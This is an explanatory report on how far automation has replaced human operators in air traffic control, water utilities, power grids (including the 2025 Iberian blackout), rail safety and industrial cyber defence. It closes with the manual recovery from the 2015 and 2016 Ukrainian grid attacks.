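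Human controllers still keep aircraft a safe distance apart, a task called separation. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer and leaves separation to controllers. Asked whether AI would replace controllers in managing the airspace, Duffy answered "hell no", according to Travel Tomorrow. Daniels, of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, welcomed a system that would help plan the day in advance, but said in April 2026 that "humans will separate airplanes", as AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports.

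SMART can still change controllers' work without taking over any of their decisions. It spreads flights out in advance, which affects how many aircraft reach each controller and when. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says he expects this to ease controllers' workload. If it does, the agency could let the lighter workload reduce fatigue, or it could give each controller more traffic and employ fewer controllers. Some unions have already warned that modernisation should not lead to job losses.

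### The dispute over how many controllers are needed

The FAA and the union agree that people should separate aircraft, but they disagree about how many people that takes. In 2025, controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA argues in its workforce plan that better scheduling could raise the average above five hours, and that this would make up the whole shortfall.

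The target of 12,563 controllers, each working traffic for four hours a shift, would supply about 50,300 hours if they all worked one shift. On paper, the existing 11,000 could supply the same total by working traffic for just under 4.6 hours each, about 34 minutes more than now. But the extra minutes have to come where and when they are needed. A controller in Reading cannot handle New York's traffic, and some of the time away from the screen may be a reserve that lets managers open another position when storms arrive.

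The union rejects the staffing model behind the new target. It blames today's shortage on the FAA's adoption of a similar plan twelve years ago, according to AvBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*. It prefers a model it helped develop, which draws on what each facility's leaders say they need on a busy day. A Transportation Research Board committee reviewed both models at Congress's request and favored the FAA's because the other could not forecast staffing from expected traffic. That is a fair reason for choosing a planning tool, but it does not show whether 1.87 is the right allowance for leave and training.

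The FAA ties software to the shortage most directly in scheduling, yet local managers still draw up shifts and record working time by hand. The plan itself calls it "difficult to understand" why the agency had no automated tools for this. Even after years of shortage, the FAA had not automated its rosters, although scheduling affects safety only indirectly and many other employers have long used software for it. Michael McCormick, a professor of air traffic management who worked on the union's preferred model, told Tuquero that the FAA would have to bargain with the union over scheduling changes. He also expects the agency to need more than 2,000 recruits a year for at least three years, whichever model it uses.

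In air traffic control, machines have so far taken over support work. The staff shortage is one argument for the new tools, but both sides have promised not to automate the decision that most needs a controller.

### One operator and more wells

Small water utilities are the clearest example of how automation lets one person look after more sites. Suppose an operator has twelve wells and tanks, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. Visiting all of them every weekday takes 40 hours a week. If sensors send the daily readings and each site needs only two visits a week, the operator can cover 30 sites in the same 40 hours. The operator still has to decide what to do about odd readings and go out to repair pumps.

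It is harder to show that utilities bought these systems because they lacked operators, and not just to save on wages. The guide for small systems hosted by West Virginia University recommends SCADA mainly because it saves on labour and vehicles, which would be a reason to buy it even where qualified operators were plentiful. Better evidence would be a utility that installed remote monitoring after advertising for a licensed operator and failing to find one, or one that bought it even though it cost more than the wages it saved.

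Ison and Brown's 2020 advice on remote access did respond to a shortage, since it was meant to let operators work while in quarantine. It does not show how many utilities followed it or kept the connection afterwards. Retirement may push utilities toward automation more strongly than sickness does. An operator with the flu returns in a fortnight, but a town whose only licensed operator retires may have a vacancy for years. For that town q stays high, and the inequality most favours a lasting purchase when q is high. The motives of covering a shortage and saving money also overlap, because scarce operators are usually expensive.

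In water systems, a person no longer needs to decide when to start and stop the well pump. A float switch can do it because the rule is simple and the tank leaves hours to notice a mistake. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging has neither a simple rule nor hours to notice a mistake. These differences probably explain which decisions machines have taken over better than the number of vacancies does.

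Remote supervision also makes each remaining operator harder to replace. In the example, one absence affects 30 sites instead of 12. If the remote connection fails, the operator needs 20 hours, or two and a half working days, to check every site once.

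## Emergencies too fast for human operators

The screens in New York's grid control room update every six seconds, and a serious problem can develop on a power grid between two updates. In an emergency this fast, even operators at their desks cannot read the screen, decide and act before the damage spreads.

### Why grids cut off customers automatically

A grid has to match supply to demand continuously. European grids run on alternating current that cycles 50 times a second (50 Hz), and this frequency follows the speed of the large generators connected to them. When a power station fails, the other generators briefly cover the deficit with the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, so the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is

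f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- f₀ is the normal frequency.
- ΔP is the power deficit.
- S is the system's rated capacity.
- H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in the spinning machines divided by S. If H is 4 seconds, the machines hold as much energy as the system delivers in four seconds at full output.

The factor of 2 arises because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy.

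With a deficit of 10% of capacity and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 / 8, or 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it falls by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Power stations with spare capacity raise their output automatically, but a large enough deficit exceeds what they can add. Ledesma's Spanish university course text, *Estabilidad de frecuencia*, treats load shedding as the remedy for such cases. Relays measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of demand when it drops below preset levels. Without load shedding, generators would start disconnecting to avoid damage, which would make the deficit larger.

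Spain's plan has eight steps between 49.5 and 48 Hz, according to *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) by CNMC, the Spanish energy and competition regulator. The first two stop the pumps that push water uphill for storage, and the other six cut off other customers. The table shows the effect of applying the first five thresholds to the 10% deficit if each step removes demand equal to 2% of capacity, relays act instantly and generators add no power.

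| Frequency reached | Time since the failure | Deficit after this step | New rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | 0.8 seconds | 8% | 0.5 Hz per second |
| 49.3 Hz | 1.2 seconds | 6% | 0.375 Hz per second |
| 49.0 Hz | 2.0 seconds | 4% | 0.25 Hz per second |
| 48.8 Hz | 2.8 seconds | 2% | 0.125 Hz per second |
| 48.6 Hz | 4.4 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The relays rebalance the grid before a screen that updates every six seconds is due to refresh. Without load shedding, the frequency would fall below 48 Hz after 3.2 seconds.

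People still decide who loses power, but in advance, when they set the thresholds and choose which districts to connect to each relay. This works if the emergency is the kind they planned for. In July 2021, when the grids of Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe's, the defence plans worked properly, according to the European regulators' agency ACER. In April 2025 the plans also operated as designed, but both countries lost power.

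### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of April 28, 2025, left more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, though ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also lists members from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator.

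The trouble began with voltage, which depends largely on reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the excess to lower the voltage, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed.

Shortly after noon, power flows across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised voltages. From 12:32:00 voltages rose quickly. Large wind and solar plants were reducing their output by about 500 MW, and because Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to output, regardless of voltage, they absorbed less as they produced less. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report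 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) give the times of what followed.

| Time | Seconds since the first large loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, 928 MW |
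| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and pushed other plants over their limits.

Red Eléctrica had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected at 12:32. It had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled voltages too low. Staff switched the reactors manually, and ENTSO-E's panel found that the staff could not connect the rest in time.

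Manual switching was therefore too slow in the final minute, but faster switching alone might not have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and the unused reactors were one such reserve. However, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the reactors had worked correctly and could not replace generators. A reactor is either connected or not, whereas a generator can adjust continuously as the voltage changes. The panel also found that several large conventional power stations had supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.

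Operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing, according to pv magazine. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Over six hours, that would be one every three and a half minutes, while the software that tests whether a grid is still secure typically runs every five or ten. At that pace, operators can make the next change before they know the effect of the last one. EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in who is blamed, but the panel agreed that manual switching was a weakness.

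Some of the automatic equipment made things worse. The panel found that protective devices at certain plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Missing fault records left the cause of some disconnections unknown, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). Relays then responded to the falling frequency within seconds by shedding load, but cutting demand leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises voltage. CNMC thinks the shedding may have added to the overvoltage.

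Commentators also blamed low inertia. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas University in Madrid, put the inertia constant in southern Spain at 1.3 seconds, below the recommended 2. At that level, the frequency of an isolated grid with a 10% power deficit would fall by 1 Hz in about half a second. But the panel concluded that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes this finding against the commentators who blamed low inertia.

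### Restarting the grid

The collapse took under 90 seconds, and restoring the Spanish transmission grid took more than 15 hours, until about 4 a.m. the next day. Much of this work still depends on people. They have to decide which power stations to start without outside power, which lines to energise and which customers to reconnect first, and then join the separate islands of supply into one grid.

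Reconnecting customers too quickly can undo the restart. Suppose operators have restarted 500 MW of capacity, with H at 4 seconds and no spare power at that moment. Connecting a district that draws 50 MW creates the same 10% deficit as before, and the frequency again falls by 0.625 Hz per second. Operators therefore add demand in small blocks and wait for the generators to catch up. They also have to agree on which station will hold the frequency steady, because two stations controlling it at once can work against each other.

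In Spain, several attempts to restart local areas failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone and radio systems failed at distribution companies and power stations. Uncontrolled solar generation made the isolated sections of the grid hard to keep stable. The panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

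Progress has been slow. CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, warned in October 2026 that the country had never fully tested its restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The same month, the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain for not updating its blackout response plan by January (RTVE, 2026, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*).

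### What Spain has automated since

According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. The panel called its recommendations voluntary. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail" and that many of the changes were already in place or under way.

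The largest change so far concerns wind and solar plants. Under a service that CNMC approved in June 2025, Red Eléctrica sends a plant a target voltage, and the plant's own controls adjust its reactive power to hold that voltage. Red Eléctrica authorised the first renewable plants that October and expected to start the service on January 1 (Red Eléctrica, 2025), but it began on March 17, 2026. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that the company had approved 15 GW of the eligible 32.5 GW by late October. Approved plants do not all provide the service all the time, so this figure overstates the help available at any moment.

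With this service, Red Eléctrica still chooses the target, but nobody has to act when the voltage moves. CNMC has been more cautious about the reactors. In March 2026 it called for faster responses and clearer rules on when to switch them. It also said that any change in how they operate should first pass a cost-benefit analysis. The Spanish government has approved new reactors, stabilising equipment and more switching relays, listed in MITECO's *Actuaciones específicas para aumentar la resiliencia de la red eléctrica*.

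Several other measures give the grid more time, roughly as a large tank does for a water system. Many plants must now change their output gradually, because sudden changes had been causing voltage to jump. Red Eléctrica has also scheduled more gas plants, which can help control voltage but cost money to run. The panel wants Spain to keep its 400 kV lines below 420 kV, as other countries do. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that level, which left no margin between a permitted voltage and a disconnection. These measures can make automation less urgent, but it is probably still necessary when a collapse takes 27 seconds.

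### Automatic braking after Chatsworth

A train driver usually has enough time to stop at a signal if he notices it. On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that text messages had distracted the driver, who sent his last one 22 seconds before the collision. The two crews could see each other's trains only a few seconds before impact.

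Congress responded within five weeks with the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. This system tracks a train's position and speed and calculates its stopping distance. A train travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) that can slow by half a metre per second every second needs 400 metres and 40 seconds to stop. The driver still runs the train, but if the driver has not begun to brake by the time the train is that far from a red signal, the system applies the brakes. In practice, it warns the driver first and allows a safety margin.

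The NTSB had been asking for such a system since 1970. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that it would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and yield safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, or about $20 spent for every $1 of benefit. By the earlier inequality, the railways should not have bought the system, but a law passed soon after a disaster required them to.

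Railways took twelve years to put positive train control fully in place. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but they had to map their tracks, obtain radio frequencies and make equipment from different companies work together. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The system was fully in place in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of track. Before then, derailments in Philadelphia in 2015 and near DuPont, Washington, in 2017 killed eleven people in total. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented both.

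The effect on safety since then is hard to measure because these accidents were already rare. The NTSB has counted about 150 accidents over roughly 50 years that the system could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, or about six a year, so a few years without a fatal collision could be luck. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or are struck at level crossings, and the system does little to protect either group. The best evidence that it works is that it stops a train that is about to pass a red signal, as a train did at Chatsworth before the collision.

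### Cyber defence

People who defend computers run short of time because there are so many flaws to handle. Software makers and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, or more than 300 a day, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That is over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 flaws, or four or five a day. Defenders could keep up with that number if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

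Software flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore fixed, though some of the others may have been reported too recently to have been dealt with. Even a published fix does not protect a water plant until someone installs it there.

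Defenders are automating several parts of this work. AI systems search code for flaws, help rank them and write fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for such systems in August 2025. Working without human help, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average of 45 minutes each. Many office networks install updates automatically, and security software can disconnect a laptop that behaves suspiciously. Operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment, differs most from office networks in these last two steps, installing fixes and disconnecting machines.

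Unlike an office computer, which can restart overnight, a controller that runs a treatment process may never be idle, and the utility may have no spare on which to test an update. NIST's guide to OT security therefore advises operators to test changes thoroughly, introduce them gradually and plan outages in advance. Rules for North America's main power grid allow 35 days to assess a security patch and another 35 to install it or plan other protection. An attacker can exploit a new flaw within days, well before those deadlines, but a faulty update can cause the same kind of disruption as an attack.

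In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated a computer on the plant's office network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for 48 hours. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

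False alarms can also trigger an automatic shutdown. Suppose security software at a plant examines 10,000 events a day and wrongly identifies one in 100,000 as an attack. If it stops the plant each time, the plant shuts down needlessly every ten days. With one real attack every ten years, there would be about 365 false shutdowns for each real attack. In an office, the same error rate would only lock somebody out of a laptop every ten days. An attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown could also cause one without taking control of the equipment.

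Shutting down is still the right response for some machines, such as gas burners, which are usually safer off. But water pumps and power stations provide services people need, and shutting down many of them at once could cause the harm an attacker wanted. The Spanish power plants that disconnected in April 2025 did so to protect their own equipment, and together they brought down the grid. If hundreds of utilities ran the same security software with the same shutdown rule, a single false alarm could have a similar effect.

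Supporters of automatic response argue that people can no longer keep up with attacks. Darktrace, a British company with a commercial interest in selling such software, has long made this case, and attacks run by AI would strengthen it. Its software also has a setting that requires a person to approve each action. On the other side, the industrial security consultant Dale Peterson argues that rushing to patch most controllers achieves little, because many of them execute any command that reaches them, patched or not. He would rather keep attackers from reaching them. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies advised against using large language models to make safety decisions in operational technology, and recommended keeping people involved.

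These positions still allow automating steps that are easy to undo. For example, blocking a suspicious remote connection leaves a self-contained PLC running its pump, and an operator can restore the link later. This should cause little disruption at a plant with staff on site, but at a utility where one operator watches 30 wells from a laptop, a false alarm would cut off the only person monitoring them.

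## How Ukrainian utilities restored power by hand in 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity companies and used them to turn off the power. The companies shut down their control systems, sent crews to the substations and restored power within about six hours. They then ran their substations by hand for months.

Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo distribute electricity around Kyiv and in two regions of western Ukraine. They take power from the national grid and deliver it through substations, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines. When a breaker opens, the customers who depend on its line lose power. Operators in a control room can open and close many of these breakers from a screen.

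### An hour of watching the cursors move

The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They had emailed infected Office documents to employees, stolen passwords, and logged in through the companies' remote-access connections, which required only a username and password. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024).

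The attackers began opening breakers at about 3:30 p.m. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, reports that the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other and left about 225,000 customers without power. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers watching cursors move across their screens and shut down substations. The attackers had changed passwords so staff could not log back in.

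In *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017) reconstructed how the operators tried to regain control. At 4:10 p.m., 40 minutes after the first breaker opened, staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with another. Staff then shut down the whole SCADA system and finally the remote-access connection. One company cut off remote access in time to save only one substation.

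The attackers had also prepared to slow the recovery.

| What the attackers did | Effect on the recovery |
|---|---|
| Corrupted the converters that link control rooms to substation equipment | Remote commands could not reach the breakers |
| Wiped workstations and servers | Staff could not restart many of the control screens |
| Scheduled backup power supplies to switch off | Servers and a telephone exchange lost power |
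| Flooded call centres with automated calls | Customers could not report where the power was out |

The converters were the hardest problem to work around because the attackers had overwritten their built-in software and the manufacturer could not repair them. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, explains that the damaged converters would have blocked remote commands even if staff had recovered their workstations. The companies would still have had to send someone to each substation where a converter had failed.

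Kyivoblenergo said the phone calls slowed its response because, without working screens, it relied on customers to report where the power was out. E-ISAC thinks the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to delay the response, but the calls could have delayed it either way. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) found that the calls disabled Kyivoblenergo's call centre for three hours, nearly as long as its outage lasted.

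### From automatic to manual

The recovery began when the utilities took SCADA offline. This stopped the attackers from opening more breakers, but the operators, who had been able to see some of the breakers opening, lost their remaining view of the network.

Crews then went out to the substations. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published by the American cybersecurity training organisation SANS, reports that they switched the substations from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. Switching to manual first mattered because the SCADA systems still contained malware, and a breaker that still responded to remote commands could have opened again after the crew closed it. Closing a breaker takes little time, so the utilities probably spent most of the outage deciding where to send people and getting them there.

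Kyivoblenergo told its customers that everyone had power again by 6:56 p.m., almost three and a half hours after the attack began. SANS puts the outages at three to six hours across the companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) gives less than four hours, which fits Kyivoblenergo but not the longest outages that other investigators describe. At 6 p.m. one important control centre lost its backup power and its staff could not reboot their system, but crews did not need that system to close breakers.

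Restoring remote control took far longer. When CISA published its account in late February 2016, all three companies were still running under constrained operations. Idaho National Laboratory reports that more than two months after the attack, the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr attribute the delay to the companies' doubts about whether their networks were safe to use again. Customers had electricity, but an ordinary fault that an operator could once have handled from a screen now required a trip to the substation.

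Based on the Ukrainian case, CISA advised other utilities to plan for safe operation or shutdown, assuming that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

### Why the substation counts differ

Published counts of the affected substations range from 27 to more than 50. E-ISAC gave "at least 27" for the three companies together, a figure already in the press, and judged that the true number was probably higher. It almost certainly was, because Kyivoblenergo alone had told its customers that the attack disconnected 30 substations, seven at 110 kV and 23 at 35 kV. That cut power to 80,000 customers, a little over a third of all those affected across the three companies.

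Whitehead and colleagues and Idaho National Laboratory put the number of affected substations above 50, and the laboratory's 2020 study gives roughly 53. Lower estimates may differ partly because of what each source counts. Whitehead and colleagues found that the attackers had taken over screens in at least 17 local dispatch centres, which were connected to more than 50 substations. The attackers could have controlled all of those substations without cutting off customers at every one. The higher figure is probably the better guide to the work the companies faced, because they had lost remote control of the substations whether or not the power there was out.

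### Why the crews could do it

The attackers had opened the breakers without damaging them, so workers could still close them on site. The companies had field staff to send, and some were probably fairly close to the substations, because the companies already ran local dispatch centres and distribution companies typically keep line crews at branch offices. These workers needed to know the network well enough to restore it without the usual display. The published accounts are better evidence that they succeeded than of how they had learned to do it.

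A distribution network is also fairly easy to run by hand. SANS points out that losing SCADA does not by itself cause a blackout. Power keeps flowing until something opens a breaker, and one of the SANS investigators had seen many utilities lose SCADA for a time without an outage. Once a crew has closed a breaker, nobody has to keep adjusting it, whereas an air traffic controller who loses radar has to keep directing aircraft.

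The national grid had also stayed up. The companies lost a little over 130 MW of demand, about 0.6% of Ukraine's peak generation in January 2022, which the Congressional Research Service put at 21.3 GW. Crews were reconnecting customers to a working grid, whereas Spain's operators had to restart theirs in 2025. In UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024), Alvaro Cardenas, who led the university's research on later attacks in Ukraine, expects that an attack that collapsed a whole grid would leave a country without power for several days.

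Mild weather also helped, as temperatures reached the fifties Fahrenheit (above 10°C) across parts of Ukraine that day, in a month when Kyiv averages 28°F (about -2°C). Many Ukrainians had lived through years of electricity rationing after independence, and hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept backup generators. A six-hour outage could have done much more harm in severe cold, in a place where hospitals had no generators.

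SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. This is an expert judgement that the Ukrainian attack did not test, since all three companies recovered. It is plausible because automation often leaves a utility with fewer crews to send. Idaho National Laboratory's 2020 study, which is mostly a fictional training case, includes this problem. Its invented utility has cut staff to save money and can send line workers to only a few substations at a time.

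The Ukrainian companies were automated enough for the attack to work, though they kept enough manual control to recover from it. E-ISAC judged that their level of automation made them especially interesting targets, since it allowed someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. If operators had needed to visit each substation to open a breaker, the attackers could not have cut the power from a distance.

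E-ISAC acknowledges that nobody outside the attacking group knows why it chose these companies. Shared technology, the regions they served or the success of earlier break-ins could also explain the choice. CISA found that the attackers had entered three other organisations without disrupting their operations. Comparing how far those organisations and the disrupted companies had automated would help to show whether automation decided where the attackers struck.

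A utility can install remote control on its breakers and still keep the manual handles and the crews trained to use them. The Ukrainian case supports keeping them, but it gives much less support to removing remote control. E-ISAC recommended that utilities prepare to disconnect whole sections of their control networks quickly and run the equipment by hand, which implies that they use remote control the rest of the time.

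### The Kyiv attack of December 2016

Almost a year later, on December 17, 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv. They struck a substation on the transmission grid, which carries electricity in bulk at high voltage to the distribution companies.

| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three distribution companies | One transmission substation |
| How the breakers opened | Attackers operated them remotely | Malware operated them automatically |
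| Demand lost | More than 130 MW | About 200 MW |
| Longest outage | About 6 hours | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| How power returned | Crews closed the breakers by hand | Staff closed the breakers by hand |

The number of people affected is less certain than the amount of power lost. UC Santa Cruz reports that a fifth of Kyiv's residents lost electricity, while Idaho National Laboratory states that fewer customers lost it than in 2015. Both could be true, because a household with several residents usually counts as one customer.

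The malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride, could send commands to breakers automatically. Joe Slowik (2018) reconstructed the attack from logs and other recovered data in *Anatomy of an attack*. The attackers had installed the malware on computers that could communicate with the substation equipment and had written a start time into its code. Two hours after the start, the program would begin erasing files on the same computers.

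In 2015 the operators could end the attack by cutting the attackers' connection, but a program already inside the substation does not need an outside connection. Salazar, Castro and colleagues note in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* that such malware can also send the same command repeatedly, faster than an operator can respond. An operator who closed a breaker from the screen could see it open again at once. It therefore became more important to take the breaker out of remote control before closing it, as crews had done in 2015.

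The recovery was also easier in one respect, because staff had only one substation to restore. The shorter outage is therefore only weak evidence that Ukrainian operators had become better at manual restoration in the year between the attacks.

### Slowik's argument about the relays

Early accounts treated the 2016 attack as another attempt to cause and prolong a blackout. In 2019, the industrial security company Dragos published an analysis by Slowik, who worked there, arguing that the attackers had wanted to cause physical damage, with the blackout as a first step. His argument depends on protective relays, which measure the current on a line and trigger the breaker if the current becomes dangerously high, as it does in a short circuit. Relays react in a fraction of a second, much faster than a worker standing beside the breaker could.

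On his account, which SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarises, the attackers planned roughly the following sequence:

1. The malware opens the breakers and cuts the power.
2. It erases files on the control computers, so that operators cannot see the state of the equipment.
3. A separate tool makes the protective relays stop responding.
4. Staff hurry to close the breakers by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done a year earlier.
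5. A surge of current reaches equipment that no longer has its protection and damages it.

The attackers would then have used the defenders' own recovery to do the damage. Large transmission equipment is slow to replace, and Slowik thought the outage could have lasted months or longer.

The best evidence for this is the relay tool, which investigators recovered with the rest of the malware. It exploited a known flaw in a type of Siemens relay. The attackers did not need it to open the breakers, so they presumably wanted it for something that would happen afterwards. They also tried to reach hundreds of control devices, many more than they disrupted, which suggests they planned more than a one-hour blackout.

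*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) gives a less alarming explanation for the tool, treating the attack on the relays as a way to prevent automatic restoration and make it harder for staff to re-energise the substation. On this reading, the attackers wanted a longer outage but did not necessarily want to destroy anything. The tool could serve either purpose, and no published statement from the attackers settles which they intended. In both cases, they expected Ukrainian staff to restore power manually and tried to interfere.

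The published timings complicate the argument, because the erasing was due two hours after the malware started but the outage lasted only about an hour and a quarter. If the breakers opened when the malware started, staff had restored power about 45 minutes before the erasing was due. The attackers may have expected a slower recovery, since recovery in 2015 had taken three to six hours. The malware could also block normal communication with field equipment before it erased anything, which may explain why the Congressional Research Service describes staff closing breakers without full visibility of essential systems.

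The relay part of the attack failed because of errors in the tool's code, and the relays kept working. When the UC Santa Cruz researchers ran the malware in a simulated grid, they found several bugs in how it communicated with equipment, and it worked with some devices but not others. Slowik acknowledged that disabling the relays might not have caused damage even if the code had worked, because substations usually have other forms of protection.

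His argument matters for anyone planning to restore power by hand, whether or not he is right about the attackers' intentions. A crew can close a breaker by hand without the operator's command, but it still depends on an automatic relay to open the breaker again when something is wrong. After an attack, crews would have to check that the relays work before closing the breakers, which would lengthen the outage. A utility that judged its crews only by how quickly they restored power would encourage them to skip the checks.

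### Hand control and modernisation since 2016

Ukraine has kept using manual control while modernising its grid. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers attribute the country's resistance to cyberattacks partly to operators' skilled use of manual overrides when they could not fully see their control systems. These observers also credit familiarity with Russian methods, foreign help, mistakes by the attackers and some luck. These explanations are hard to separate, and manual skill cannot explain how defenders stopped some attacks before any breaker opened.

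The attack of April 2022 was one of these. A new version of the malware targeted a regional utility and affected nine substations, but Ukrainian defenders quickly detected and neutralised it. The attackers had apparently learned from 2016. UC Santa Cruz found that they had removed the earlier bugs and written the addresses of specific devices into the program. According to O'Meara and Livingston's timeline in *ELECTRUM & KAMACITE*, the attackers had also shortened the delay before the erasing began from two hours to ten minutes, which would have given staff restoring power by hand much less time before they lost their screens.

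Attackers did cause another outage that October. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) concluded that the Russia-linked group Sandworm had probably opened a substation's breakers with tools already present in the control system. O'Meara and Livingston add that the substation ran a version of its control software that the manufacturer no longer supported. Nearly seven years after the 2015 attack, at least one Ukrainian substation still had breakers that an intruder could open through software, so Ukraine had not removed remote control from its whole grid.

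Ukraine moved toward more technology before the full-scale Russian invasion of February 2022, investing in modernising the transmission system, stockpiling spare equipment and modelling emergencies. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, and Energoatom, the nuclear power company, run their own fibre-optic networks, which carry signals for protective relays and automatic emergency controls. These private networks give attackers fewer ways in than the public internet does, and they make more automation practical. When the war damaged communications, grid operators also used Starlink satellite terminals.

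By then missiles and drones had become a far greater threat to the grid than malware. By the spring of 2023 they had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory, according to a United Nations assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service. The average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks between October 10 and the end of December 2022. Crews can close a breaker that an attacker has opened, but if a missile has destroyed the transformer, they need a new one. The stockpiles of spare equipment were more useful against this threat than manual switching.

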